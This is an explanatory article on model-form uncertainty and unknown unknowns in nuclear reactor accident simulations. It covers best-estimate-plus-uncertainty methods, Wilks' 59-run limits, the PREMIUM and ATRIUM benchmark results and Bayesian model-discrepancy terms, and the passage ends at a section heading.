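# Model-form uncertainty and unknown unknowns that input-uncertainty propagation leaves out

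## What input-uncertainty propagation covers and what it leaves out

Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model's equations and structure are right, as distinct from the values of its inputs. It is an old problem in nuclear safety, where regulators license reactors partly on computer simulations of accidents that the plant has never had. Analysts commonly put probability distributions on the inputs of such a simulation, run it many times and report a high value from the spread of the results. The spread shows how much the uncertain inputs affect the results, but it does not account for wrong equations, physical processes missing from the program, or accidents that nobody thought to simulate. Errors and hazards that the analysts have not identified at all are unknown unknowns, and no input represents them. AI risk models, which are structured calculations that link an AI system's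 capabilities or use to the probability and size of harm, have the same problem, and experts still dispute how to build them.

### The accident, the code and the limit

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel, which keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. Emergency systems must then refill the reactor before the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, gets too hot. Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle, so it can shatter.

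Analysts simulate the accident with a computer program, which nuclear engineers call a code. A system code covers the reactor together with its pipes, pumps and emergency supplies. It solves balance equations for water and steam. These equations also need formulas that engineers have fitted to experiments, such as those for friction and heat transfer. The most important output here is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature that the tubes reach in the simulation.

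The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits that temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal would keep this limit but add an alternative section, 50.46a, which the NRC's draft guidance describes as voluntary. The alternative sets no fixed temperature, and only the guidance lists 1,204 °C as an acceptable limit. The existing section governs until a final version takes effect.

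The existing section lets a licensee use either a model with prescribed features or, since an amendment of September 1988, a realistic model. A licensee who uses a realistic model must compare it with experimental data, assess the uncertainties "in the analysis method and inputs", and show a high probability that the calculated result meets the criteria. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU). It adds a quantified uncertainty to the result of a realistic code instead of using pessimistic models and inputs throughout.

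The rule's wording covers the method as well as the inputs, whereas most current BEPU methods rely on propagating input uncertainties to the output, as Wang, Wu and Kozlowski (2023) note in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*. This difference may soon matter more. One provision of the 2026 proposal, summarized in Nuclear News's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), would let licensees change some calculation methods without prior review if they run an acceptable program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. More would then depend on the licensee's judgment of what its uncertainty figure includes.

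### Parametric propagation in five steps

Parametric propagation means sampling uncertain inputs from probability distributions, running the model on each sample and estimating the uncertainty from the spread of outputs. In *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) applied this method to a break 3 to 8 inches across in a generic 1,000-megawatt reactor.

1. The analyst fixes the accident and the output to compare with a limit.
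2. The analyst lists the inputs that could move that output. Yu and colleagues arrived at 46, drawing on earlier studies that rank physical phenomena by importance.
3. Each input gets a range and a distribution. In this study every break size between 3 and 8 inches was equally likely. The delay before emergency injection ran from 15 to 27 seconds, and a multiplier on the code's formula for flow through the break ran from about 0.75 to 1.25.
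4. A sampling program draws one value for every input, which makes a complete input set, and repeats the draw. Yu and colleagues drew 59 sets for each of three arrangements of working injection pumps, 177 in all.
5. The code runs once on each set, and the analyst reads the uncertainty off the outputs.

Yu and colleagues used these runs to find the most influential inputs. In a plain BEPU analysis, the analyst would take a 95/95 limit from them. With 59 independent random runs, that limit is the highest output.

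The number 59 comes from a method by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Let T be the temperature that 95% of the code's possible outputs stay below. A random run gives a temperature below T with probability 0.95, so all 59 runs do with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. The highest run therefore reaches T or more with a probability just above 95%. With 58 runs, the probability is just under 95%. The result does not depend on the shape of the output distribution or the number of inputs, which is much of the method's appeal when a code is slow to run.

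Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from the Spanish nuclear regulator, gives the general definition behind such limits. For an upper limit U, computed from a random sample S of the output Y, it becomes:

P_S { P_Y ( Y ≤ U(S) ) ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is the chance that Y, the code's output under the chosen input distributions, is at or below U, and it should be at least 95%. The outer probability is the chance that a random sample produces a U that meets this condition, which is also at least 95%. Both probabilities describe the code's output, so they do not establish that the real cladding temperature has a 95% probability of staying below U.

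Even as a statement about Y, the limit is only as good as the distributions in step 3. Wang and colleagues report that analysts have often set the ranges by expert judgment, and that PREMIUM, an international project on the question, ended with no consensus on how to do better. This is a weakness, but better distributions would fix it within the same method.

### The term that never enters a run

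Two equations from Mendizábal Sanz show where that reach ends. The first describes the calculation:

Y = M(X, C)

Y is the calculated safety output, such as the peak cladding temperature. M is the transformation from inputs to outputs that the code performs. C stands for the calibration parameters, the numbers that engineers tune so that the model matches data. X stands for all the other inputs, among them starting conditions, boundary conditions and geometry. The second equation describes reality:

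Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

Y_true is the value the real accident would produce. D(X), the model discrepancy (also called model inadequacy), is the difference between that value and the calculated one. It depends on X because a code may be accurate for a large break but inaccurate for a small one.

Propagation samples X and C, runs M on them and collects the values of Y. None of the runs includes D(X), so the spread of their outputs cannot reflect it. The uncertainty of Y_true combines the uncertainties of Y and D(X), and propagation supplies only the first. The analyst cannot simply add D(X) afterwards. Mendizábal Sanz points out that anyone who knew D(X) exactly could add it to Y and would have a perfect model. Estimating it requires information about the real process and further assumptions.

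Input-uncertainty propagation covers the part of model-form uncertainty that someone has recognized and turned into a number. For example, engineers sample a range of multipliers on the break-flow formula because they know the formula is imperfect. Mendizábal Sanz agrees that uncertainty propagated from C reflects the imperfection of the model, since a perfect model would need no calibration. But a multiplier can only make an existing term larger or smaller. It cannot correct a formula that has the wrong shape across the whole range of conditions, and it cannot make up for a term the code lacks.

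The study by Yu and colleagues gives a good example of an error that input-uncertainty propagation leaves out. Their code divides the reactor core too coarsely to show local temperature peaks. They print 12 of their 46 inputs, and none of those 12 describes this defect. They dealt with it outside the sampling, by comparing the results with a limit of 600 °C instead of the usual 1,200 °C. The lower limit is a conservative choice within a realistic analysis. It protects against an error they knew about, but they could not have determined how large the allowance should be by running more samples.

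### Sources of uncertainty

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave the standard classification of six sources of uncertainty. Most of them appear in the two equations.

| Source | Meaning | Place in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Nobody knows the right value of some fixed input | C, and the fixed part of X |
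| Parametric variability | Some inputs differ from case to case, as the size of a break does | The varying part of X |
| Code uncertainty | Nobody knows the code's output for inputs on which it has not yet run | M, known only at the points already run |
| Model inadequacy | Reality differs from the output even when the inputs are right | D(X) |
| Residual variability | The real process gives different results when the same conditions recur | Y_true, with no term of its own |
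| Observation error | A measurement differs from the value it measures | Neither equation; it enters when someone compares Y_true with data |

Sampling the inputs accounts for parameter uncertainty and parametric variability, and more runs of the code reduce code uncertainty. Model inadequacy, residual variability and observation error concern the real process or its measurement, so running the code provides no information about them.

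Comparing a model with experiments requires a separate term for observation error. Wang and colleagues, following Kennedy and O'Hagan, write a measurement as the sum of the model's output, a discrepancy δ(x) and an observation error ε. They attribute δ to incomplete or inaccurate physics. They also list numerical error among the origins of uncertainty in reactor codes. It arises because a computer solves the equations approximately, on a finite grid and in finite time steps. In the two-equation scheme, this error belongs in D(X) too, because M is whatever the code actually computes, so there can be a discrepancy even when the physics is exactly right.

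### Three kinds of omission

Model discrepancy is the broadest omission. In reactor codes, a common cause is applying a formula fitted under one set of conditions to another. Wang and colleagues warn that the formulas in TRACE, a code that simulates reactor accidents, may lose accuracy outside the conditions of the experiments they were based on.

A missing phenomenon is a process that affects the real outcome but is absent from the model. Its effect is part of D(X), so it is one cause of discrepancy, but it deserves its own name because it is harder to find. Adjusting the formulas already in the code will not reveal it, and an experiment that also lacks the process will agree with the code because both omit it.

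The US temperature limit of 1,204 °C doesn't account for the hydrogen that cladding absorbs as it corrodes in service, which makes it turn brittle faster in an accident. In the 2026 proposal, the NRC acknowledges that the existing criteria may not always preserve the cladding's ductility and that some cladding may need a lower limit. For such cladding, even an analyst with a perfect uncertainty band around the calculated temperature would be comparing it with the wrong limit.

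Scenario incompleteness occurs when a risk analysis omits event sequences that can cause the harm. It concerns probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely serious damage is and how it could happen. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts from an initiating event such as a pipe break and splits at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path through the tree is a sequence with an outcome. To find the probabilities at the splits, analysts use fault trees, which trace the failure of one system back through "and" and "or" connections to the human errors and failures of pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it.

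Yu and colleagues give a small event tree for their pipe break, with six sequences that depend on high-pressure injection, low-pressure injection and the later recirculation of the water. Three sequences end in success and account for 99.38%, 0.37% and 0.12% of cases. The other three end in a melted core, at 0.09%, 0.04% and a share that rounds to zero. The six figures add up to 100% because the tree divides the probability of the break among its branches, and they would still do so if the tree omitted a sequence. Analysts can put distributions on the failure rates and propagate them through the tree, but the resulting band covers only the probability of the listed sequences. Even a perfect simulation code would not find a missing sequence, because it simulates only the accidents that someone gives it.

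### A worked example: 59 runs or 1,000

A hypothetical example shows how separate the two kinds of error are. Suppose a code's calculated peak cladding temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 990 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C, so that their true 95th percentile is about 1,089 °C. The analyst, who does not know this distribution, makes 59 runs and reports the highest value, 1,100 °C, as the 95/95 limit. This is 104 °C below the regulatory limit of 1,204 °C. The report is correct as a statement about the code's output, because 1,100 °C is above the true 95th percentile.

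Now suppose the code omits a real process that adds 120 °C in every case, so D(X) = 120 °C. Real temperatures then have a mean of 1,110 °C and a 95th percentile of about 1,209 °C, which is over the limit. Only about 43% of them fall below the reported 1,100 °C.

A reviewer who finds 59 runs too few may ask for 1,000. The 39th highest value, rather than the highest, then serves as the 95/95 limit. Limits from repeated batches of 59 runs would scatter around 1,129 °C with a standard deviation of about 27 °C, so the original 1,100 °C was rather low. Limits from batches of 1,000 would scatter around 1,096 °C with a standard deviation of only about 4 °C. But the larger sample doesn't change D(X), which is still 120 °C, or the real 95th percentile, which is still 1,209 °C. As Mendizábal Sanz notes, this sort of statistical uncertainty approaches zero as the sample grows. In the example, the limit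 would then settle at 1,089 °C, still 120 °C below the real 95th percentile.

The larger sample can even make matters slightly worse. A limit from 59 runs lies on average about 40 °C above the percentile it is meant to bound, while a limit from 1,000 runs lies only about 7 °C above it. The extra margin from the small sample happens to cover part of what the propagation omits. An analyst who does more runs to remove that margin, and then uses the difference to run the reactor harder, has less protection than before.

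The constant 120 °C error in the example is a simplification. A real discrepancy would vary with the conditions and could be negative, which would make the reported limit pessimistic. Under the eCFR text, an error in an accepted model is significant if it changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (about 28 °C), and the licensee must then report it within 30 days. The error in the example is more than four times that size. The duty to report begins when somebody discovers the error. Comparing the 1,000 runs with one another can't reveal it because they all contain it equally, but a measurement of the real process might.

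## Testing the uncertainty band against experiments it was not fitted to

Defenders of input-uncertainty propagation argue that it can account for model error. Engineers can set the range of each multiplier on a code's formulas by comparing the code with experiments. On this view, any error in the code appears as a mismatch that widens the ranges, and propagating those ranges carries the error into the final band. Model error then needs no separate term D(X), because the calibration parameters C already account for it.

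Experiments can check whether the ranges account for the model's error. If they do, a band computed from them should enclose roughly the stated proportion of measurements from a facility that was not used to set them. Most of the sixteen organisations in PREMIUM, a benchmark run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), made that comparison. The benchmark's final report is NEA's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017).

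### Fitting multipliers backwards

Fitting, which engineers call inverse uncertainty quantification, infers inputs from measured outputs. Suppose a code calculates a cladding temperature of 850 °C, the measured temperature is 880 °C, and raising the heat-transfer multiplier by 0.1 lowers the calculated temperature by 20 °C. Lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.85 would remove the error. Repeating this for every measurement gives a set of multipliers, whose distribution becomes an input distribution for plant calculations.

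The heat-transfer multiplier can be fitted to remove the 30 °C difference whatever caused it. If the cause is a process that the code lacks, the multiplier compensates for it and the code agrees with the experiment for the wrong reason. In another facility, where the missing process accounts for a 60 °C difference, the same code would need a multiplier of 0.7. Wang (2024), in *Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*, adds a separate discrepancy term to the fit to help avoid this kind of overfitting.

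Real fits involve several multipliers and several outputs at once, and the PREMIUM teams used different methods to share out the error:

- CIRCÉ, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), takes the code's errors, the sensitivity of each output to each multiplier and the measurement uncertainty. It estimates the median and standard deviation of each multiplier that make the observed errors most likely. It assumes that outputs respond roughly linearly and that multipliers, or their logarithms, follow a normal distribution.
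- FFTBM, from the University of Pisa, varies one multiplier at a time and ends its range where agreement with the measured curve has worsened by a set amount.
- DIPE, from the French safety institute IRSN, builds a distribution from the share of measurements that the calculations cover as the multiplier changes.
- The German organisation GRS and the Belgian company Tractebel widened their ranges step by step until the resulting band enclosed the data.

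The GRS and Tractebel approach adjusts the input ranges until the calculations agree with the fitted experiments, so this agreement is not evidence that the ranges are right. NEA therefore distinguishes confirmation, which propagates the ranges through simulations of the experiments used to derive them, from validation, which uses other experiments.

### From FEBA to PERICLES

PREMIUM dealt with reflooding, the stage of a loss-of-coolant accident in which emergency water rises through the hot core. At first the rods are too hot for water to wet them, and only steam and droplets cool their upper parts. A boundary called the quench front then climbs the rods, and the cladding temperature drops abruptly as it passes. The teams had to calculate the cladding temperatures and the quench time, which is when that drop occurs.

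The teams fitted their ranges to FEBA, a bundle of 25 electrically heated rods. The experimenters heated the rods to roughly 800 °C and let in water at about 40 °C from below. Six tests combined two water speeds with three pressures. The validation facility, PERICLES, had 357 rods in three assemblies side by side, and in four of its six tests the middle assembly had more power than its neighbours. Steam and water could flow sideways between the assemblies, which a single bundle like FEBA does not reproduce. The teams calculated the PERICLES tests blind, using the ranges they had fitted to FEBA.

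The specification required 200 runs per test and a band from the 5th lowest value to the 195th. This band should enclose (195 − 5)/(200 + 1), or about 94.5%, of further runs. Applying that figure to measurements assumes that a measurement behaves like another run of the code, and the defenders' reply amounts to the same assumption.

In FEBA, the bands enclosed 83% of the measured values on average (88% for temperatures and 77% for quench times), which is below the expected share even though the teams had used these data for fitting. In PERICLES, the average fell to 65% (60% for temperatures and 70% for quench times). The bands missed 12 to 13 of the 36 PERICLES values on average, while bands with the expected coverage would miss about 2. Depending on the value, 37% to 87% of the teams enclosed it, so none of the 36 reached the expected share. The count was also generous, because IRSN, which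 did the counting, accepted any measurement above the lower bound when a team's runs never reached an upper bound for a quench time.

CEA's analysts compared every team's bands with the measured curves and sorted the contributions into groups. NEA does not give a coverage percentage for each team.

| FEBA data | PERICLES data | Contributions | Width of PERICLES bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed | Enclosed | IRSN (France), PSI (Switzerland), Shanghai Jiao Tong University (China), Tractebel (Belgium), University of Pisa (Italy), VTT (Finland) | Wide or very wide |
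| Mostly enclosed | Not always enclosed | CVRez (Czech Republic), OKBM with the KORSAR code (Russia), UPC and CSN (Spain) | Medium |
| Enclosed except near quenching or at the start | Generally not enclosed | Bel V (Belgium), CEA (France), GRS (Germany), OKBM with the RELAP code (Russia) | Narrow or medium; GRS very wide |
| Not enclosed | Generally not enclosed | KAERI (South Korea, two contributions), KINS (South Korea) | Narrow or medium |

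Every contribution that enclosed the PERICLES data had wide or very wide bands. Width alone was not enough, since GRS had a very wide band around a poor central calculation and still missed the data. None of the eight contributions that relied on CIRCÉ alone is in the top row.

### Scoring coverage against width

Coverage alone would reward a team for reporting an enormous band, so IRSN computed two scores for each one. The informativeness score measures how narrow a band is. If a team's band runs from L to U, and the lowest and highest bounds from any team are L_min and U_max, then

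informativeness = 1 − (U − L) / [2 (U_max − L_min)]

The score is 0.5 for a band as wide as the full spread of all teams and approaches 1 as the band narrows. The calibration score, which is unrelated to tuning a model, measures how close the measurement is to the team's central calculated value. It is 1 when the two are equal, falls linearly to 0 at either end of the band, and is 0 outside it.

For example, a team might calculate a central value of 900 °C with a band from 800 to 1,000 °C, when the measured value is 950 °C. If all teams' bounds lie between 700 and 1,100 °C, the team's informativeness is 0.75 and its calibration is 0.5. Doubling the width of the band without improving the calculation would lower informativeness to 0.5 and raise calibration to 0.75, so a reviewer has to read the two scores together.

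The two were negatively correlated across the teams, at −0.6 in FEBA and −0.8 in PERICLES. For each of the 36 PERICLES outputs, no single value lay inside every team's band.

VTT's contribution is among the successful ones in the top row of the table, but Alku (2013), in a thesis on that contribution, *Quantification of APROS' physical model uncertainties*, found its fitted ranges so wide that their usefulness was limited. One range let the multiplier on heat transfer to steam vary from 0.05 to 1.7. Heat transfer to steam is one of the simpler processes in the calculation, so a range this wide more likely reflects errors from elsewhere in the code or from the fit than uncertainty about the process itself.

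### Why the bands missed

The fitting method mattered more than the code. CEA and IRSN both used the CATHARE code and fitted a multiplier to the same formula for friction between steam and droplets above the quench front. CEA's fitting method, CIRCÉ, gave a range of 0.73 to 0.77, while IRSN's, DIPE, gave 0.1 to 7.3. NEA attributes the difference mainly to the methods' different assumptions about how the parameters depend on one another.

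The bands also depended on users' choices, which probably account for part of what looks like an effect of the method. CEA and Bel V applied CIRCÉ to the same version of CATHARE and got significantly different bands, because they had built different models of the facility and chosen different multipliers. All the teams together considered 72 inputs, but only six were judged influential by at least five teams. The Spanish team fitted the same three multipliers with both CIRCÉ and FFTBM and obtained fairly similar ranges, for example 0.75 to 1.37 and 0.59 to 1.26 for one heat-transfer multiplier.

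Teams in an earlier NEA benchmark, BEMUSE, had already run into this problem. They calculated a large pipe break in a test reactor called LOFT and then in the Zion power plant in Illinois. Nine of the ten teams propagated input uncertainties, while the University of Pisa carried over errors in the outputs. Alku recounts that even users of the same code could assign very different distributions to its physical models. In a doctoral thesis at Pisa, Kovtonyuk concludes from the international benchmarks that such judgments greatly affect the results, including the upper limits. BEMUSE's advice was to make more runs when a limit comes close to the regulatory one, but teams with different input distributions would still report different limits however many runs they made.

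A multiplier's fitted range also depends on which other multipliers were fitted with it. The fit divides the total error among the multipliers the analyst chose, so adding or dropping one changes the ranges of the others. The ranges also depend on which measurements are used. Without pressure measurements, for instance, a fit cannot separate the effects of steam-water friction and heat transfer, yet most teams left these measurements out. KAERI and KINS fitted only to cladding temperatures, and their bands missed the quench times in FEBA itself. Analysts who combine a published range for one multiplier with their own choice of others have no reason to expect the right total error.

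Recalibration was particularly harmful. Most CIRCÉ users let it move the centre of a multiplier's distribution away from 1 to remove an average error. Some of the resulting ranges, including CEA's for friction, were narrower than the accuracy of the experimental data could justify. The new centre also did not always work for other experiments. Most codes predicted a quench front that climbed too fast in FEBA and too slowly in PERICLES, so a correction that slowed it for FEBA could make the PERICLES predictions worse. When CEA repeated its fit without recalibration, its bands were slightly wider and enclosed the PERICLES data far better.

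The facilities differed in temperature as well as size. FEBA's rods started hotter than those in PERICLES and its water was colder, so there was more heat to remove and the tests lasted longer. RELAP, the most widely used code in the benchmark, may use a different heat-transfer formula when the user models sideways flow, and the FEBA range might not apply to that formula. Several teams also changed the computational grid, with Bel V going from 46 vertical cells for FEBA to 11 for PERICLES.

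### Wrong equations or the wrong experiments

NEA is inclined to blame the data because six tests in one small bundle did not represent the conditions in PERICLES. CEA's repeat partly supports this. Its coverage improved greatly without any change to the code's equations, so some of the failure came from how the team had fitted and centred its multipliers.

But a poor choice of data cannot be the whole explanation. An error that changes sign between two facilities suggests that a formula has the wrong shape, which no constant multiplier can correct. Within FEBA, too, the discrepancy depended on the conditions, as D(X) does in the equation for Y_true. The Pisa team noticed that its predicted peak temperatures were more accurate at the higher water speed, although its band was about equally wide at both speeds.

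PREMIUM cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the grid, the choice of formulas and the physics all changed at once between FEBA and PERICLES. But its results support only part of the defenders' reply. Multipliers can account for model error within the conditions of the experiments used to derive them. Beyond those conditions, the band holds only if the error stays similar or the ranges happen to be wide enough, and the propagation itself cannot show whether either is true. The same limit applies to a power plant, which differs from FEBA much more than PERICLES does.

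### SAPIUM and ATRIUM

PREMIUM concentrated on fitting and validation, but many of its disagreements arose earlier, when teams chose outputs, experiments and ways of modelling the facility. NEA's next project produced guidance for the whole process, *SAPIUM* (2023), which prescribes five steps: specify the problem, assemble and assess the experiments, select and assess the simulation model, fit the input uncertainties, and validate them. The analyst then judges whether the result is adequate for the plant.

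From 2022 to 2025, 21 institutions from 11 countries tried out the guidance in a follow-up project, ATRIUM. *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety* (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025) gives the main results. The participants agreed that each experiment chosen should be representative, meaning it provides relevant information about the accident, and that the set should be complete, meaning it covers the accident's physical conditions.

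The first exercise concerned critical flow, the maximum rate at which water and steam can escape through a break. Although the participants shared selection criteria, almost all of them chose a different list of experiments. Most discarded the tests with short nozzles, commonly because their code did not simulate them well enough. Discarding these tests is reasonable if the accident being studied involves nothing similar, but it removes the clearest evidence of structural error before the fit begins, so no data support the resulting uncertainty band for short nozzles.

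The exercise did produce one firm technical finding. Only hierarchical methods gave bands that enclosed 95% of the experimental points used for fitting. A one-level method assumes that a multiplier has a single true value and estimates it ever more precisely as data accumulate. If the multiplier that fits best varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 tests pin down its average to about 0.02, and a band built on 0.02 will miss most individual tests. A hierarchical method lets the multiplier differ between tests,

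λ_i ~ N(m, σ²)

where λ_i is the multiplier for test i, m is the average and σ the spread between tests. More data make the estimate of σ more precise without driving it to zero.

CEA's own contribution shows that this can work well. CEA fitted multipliers to 275 tests, and the resulting bands enclosed all but three of them, as well as every test in the validation set. The fitted ranges were broad. For example, 95% of the distribution for the multiplier on steam formation as pressure falls lay between 0.53 and 3.72. The validation set included 48 tests from the same experimental programmes, set aside because the code's response did not suit the fitting method. These are a weaker check than tests from a new facility. CEA used CIRCÉ, a hierarchical method that had done badly in PREMIUM, so a hierarchical form does not guarantee good results either. This time CEA had far more data and had examined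 them more carefully.

The second exercise covered heat transfer after the rods have dried out, which is closer to the subject of PREMIUM. Consensus was harder to reach: four participants rated the THTF facility the least representative of the candidates, and three rated it the most representative. The participants that Ghione and colleagues compare chose different experiments and modelling strategies and got different errors. Again, only hierarchical methods passed the confirmation check.

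The last exercise applied fitted ranges to a pipe break in Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, which reproduces a whole cooling system at 1/48 scale. According to NEA's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*, participants discussed the results at a final meeting in November 2025, when the final report was still in preparation. GRS (2025) returned to the older FEBA and PERICLES data, also used the FLECHT test series, and lists a larger experimental database among the improvements its fitting needs.

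### A procedure for reviewers

The benchmarks suggest a test that a reviewer can require of anyone who claims that fitted input ranges already cover model error.

1. **Hold out a whole facility.** Tests left out at random from the fitted facility share its geometry and its peculiarities. Choose a facility that differs from the fitted ones in some of the ways that the plant does, such as size, pressure or sideways flow. Ask for a list of all discarded experiments, with reasons.
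2. **Freeze the analysis first.** The analyst fixes the code version, the rules for building the grid, the multipliers and their distributions before seeing the held-out measurements. The analyst also reports crashed runs. Two PREMIUM teams replaced theirs with new ones, which can trim the band if extreme temperatures caused the crashes.
3. **Count coverage.** For a band from the r-th to the s-th of n ordered runs, the expected share is (s − r)/(n + 1). At 94.5%, the chance of five or more misses among 36 independent measurements is only about 5%. Measurements from one test tend to miss together, so count the tests with misses too. Count temperatures and quench times separately, and do not accept an upper bound that the runs never reached.
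4. **Check the width.** Compare the band with the distance between the calculated value and the safety limit. A band that covers everything by spanning that distance several times over cannot support a decision.
5. **Inspect the misses.** Note whether each measurement lies above or below the band, since a temperature above it is the dangerous case for a safety limit. Then plot the errors against pressure, flow, height and time. Scatter on both sides with no pattern suggests that the ranges are too narrow. If the errors lie mostly on one side, or drift as a condition changes, suspect the structure of the model or the way the analyst represented the facility.
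6. **Refit with both facilities.** If the two sets of data require incompatible multipliers under the same modelling choices, the formula probably has the wrong shape, and widening its range only hides the problem. If one moderate range serves both, the original data were probably too few. The held-out facility has now become fitting data, so the new band needs another one for its own test.

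## Adding a model-discrepancy term

When no single range of multipliers works for two facilities, an analyst can estimate the discrepancy D(X) from the experiments and add it to the prediction. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls this an explicit treatment of model error. An implicit treatment leaves the equations unchanged and inflates the uncertainty of the parameters or measurements until it covers the error. The PREMIUM teams that used very wide multiplier ranges were in effect treating model error implicitly.

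### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

The best-known explicit method comes from Kennedy and O’Hagan, whose 2001 paper also supplied the six sources of uncertainty. For experiment number i, it takes the form

z_i = M(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

Here z_i is the measurement, x_i is the known experimental conditions, such as pressure and flow, and M is the code. The calibration parameters (C in the earlier equations) at their best values are θ. The discrepancy function δ corresponds to D(X), and ε_i is the measurement error. The original version also multiplies M by a constant estimated in the fit.

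The method is Bayesian. The analyst gives every unknown a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known before the data arrive, and the data turn it into a posterior. Since δ is a whole function, its prior must be a distribution over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the values of δ at any set of conditions follow a joint normal distribution. Its mean is often zero, and a common form for its covariance is

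Cov[δ(x), δ(x′)] = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The variance σ² sets how large the model's errors typically are. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two conditions must be before the error at one stops being informative about the error at the other. Errors have a correlation of 0.61 at conditions one length scale apart and about 0.01 at conditions three length scales apart.

Suppose, hypothetically, that σ is 40 °C and ℓ is 1 bar of pressure. One test at 4 bar gives a cladding temperature 30 °C above the calculated one, with a measurement error of 10 °C (one standard deviation). The Gaussian process then gives these corrections:

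| Pressure | Correction to the code | Standard deviation of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bar | +28 °C | 10 °C |
| 5 bar | +17 °C | 32 °C |
| 7 bar | 0 °C | 40 °C |

The correction is large and fairly certain near the test, but three length scales away it has vanished and the uncertainty is back to the analyst's original 40 °C.

A full calculation runs from the data to a prediction interval as follows:

1. The analyst chooses priors for θ, σ and ℓ, or estimates σ and ℓ from the data and fixes them.
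2. If the code is slow, the analyst runs it at a few hundred settings and fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that is often a second Gaussian process.
3. For each candidate θ, the computer subtracts the code's output from the measurements. It then works out how probable the remaining errors are under a normal distribution whose covariance adds up measurement error, discrepancy and emulator error.
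4. A sampling algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws thousands of values of θ in proportion to that probability times the prior.
5. For a new condition x, the computer takes each sampled θ, calculates M(x, θ), draws a matching value of δ(x) and adds the two. The spread of the sums is a prediction interval for reality.

Parametric propagation alone would include only the uncertainty in M(x, θ). If the sampled parameters gave a standard deviation of 25 °C at 5 bar, the 95% interval would be about ±49 °C. Adding the discrepancy term, with the standard deviation of 32 °C from the table, widens the interval to about ±80 °C and moves its centre up by 17 °C. This treats the two sources of uncertainty as independent for simplicity.

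The three-part covariance in step 3 is still current practice. *Nuclear Data Adjustment for Nonlinear Applications in the OECD/NEA WPNCS SG14 Benchmark* (2025) uses the same sum to adjust nuclear cross sections. The normal distribution, though, is assumed for convenience. Smyl shows two simulations, one of a deformed steel plate and one of electrical voltages, whose errors are clearly not normally distributed.

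### The simple machine

In 2014 Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns an effort x into an amount of work y. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it follows a curve:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At x = 4, the line with the true slope gives 2.60 and the real machine gives 2.17. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) lists the estimates of β that an analyst gets from noisy measurements without a discrepancy term, with standard deviations in brackets.

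| Number of observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true slope lies three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than six after 91, so more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The problem is less severe for the lowest efforts, where the curve is nearly straight. With 91 observations, the true slope of 0.65 is still just within two standard deviations of the estimate, but there too the estimate is converging to 0.605.

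The predictions are also inaccurate. With the slope of 0.571 estimated from 91 observations up to x = 4, the model predicts 3.43 at x = 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, but the real machine delivers 3.00.

O'Hagan's second example is closer to a reactor calculation because it estimates a peak temperature, among other quantities. An object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The real peak is 12.17, at time 2.24. An analyst who fits a slightly wrong formula to 91 observations from before time 1 gets a peak of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55. With 91 observations that run up to time 4, and so include the peak, the estimate is 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. This is closer to the real peak but four standard deviations too low. For a safety limit, a small underestimate with a tiny stated uncertainty can do more harm than a large overestimate.

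Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process to the simple machine model makes the posterior for β much broader and stops it from tightening around the wrong value as data accumulate. In O'Hagan's results, however, the posterior still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data, such as at x = 1.5, are good and improve with more observations.

To recover the slope, the analyst has to know something about friction. Zero effort produces zero work, losses are negligible at very low effort, and they grow as the effort rises. O'Hagan builds this knowledge into the Gaussian process for δ by requiring that δ and its slope be zero at x = 0 and that the slope be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The condition on the slope at zero matters most, because it forces β to equal the slope of the real curve at the origin, which is 0.65. Measurements at low effort then determine β, and δ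 accounts for the curvature at higher effort. None of the conditions fixes how fast the losses grow beyond the range of the data, and O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation needs even better prior knowledge than estimating the parameter does.

### Dividing an error between parameters and discrepancy

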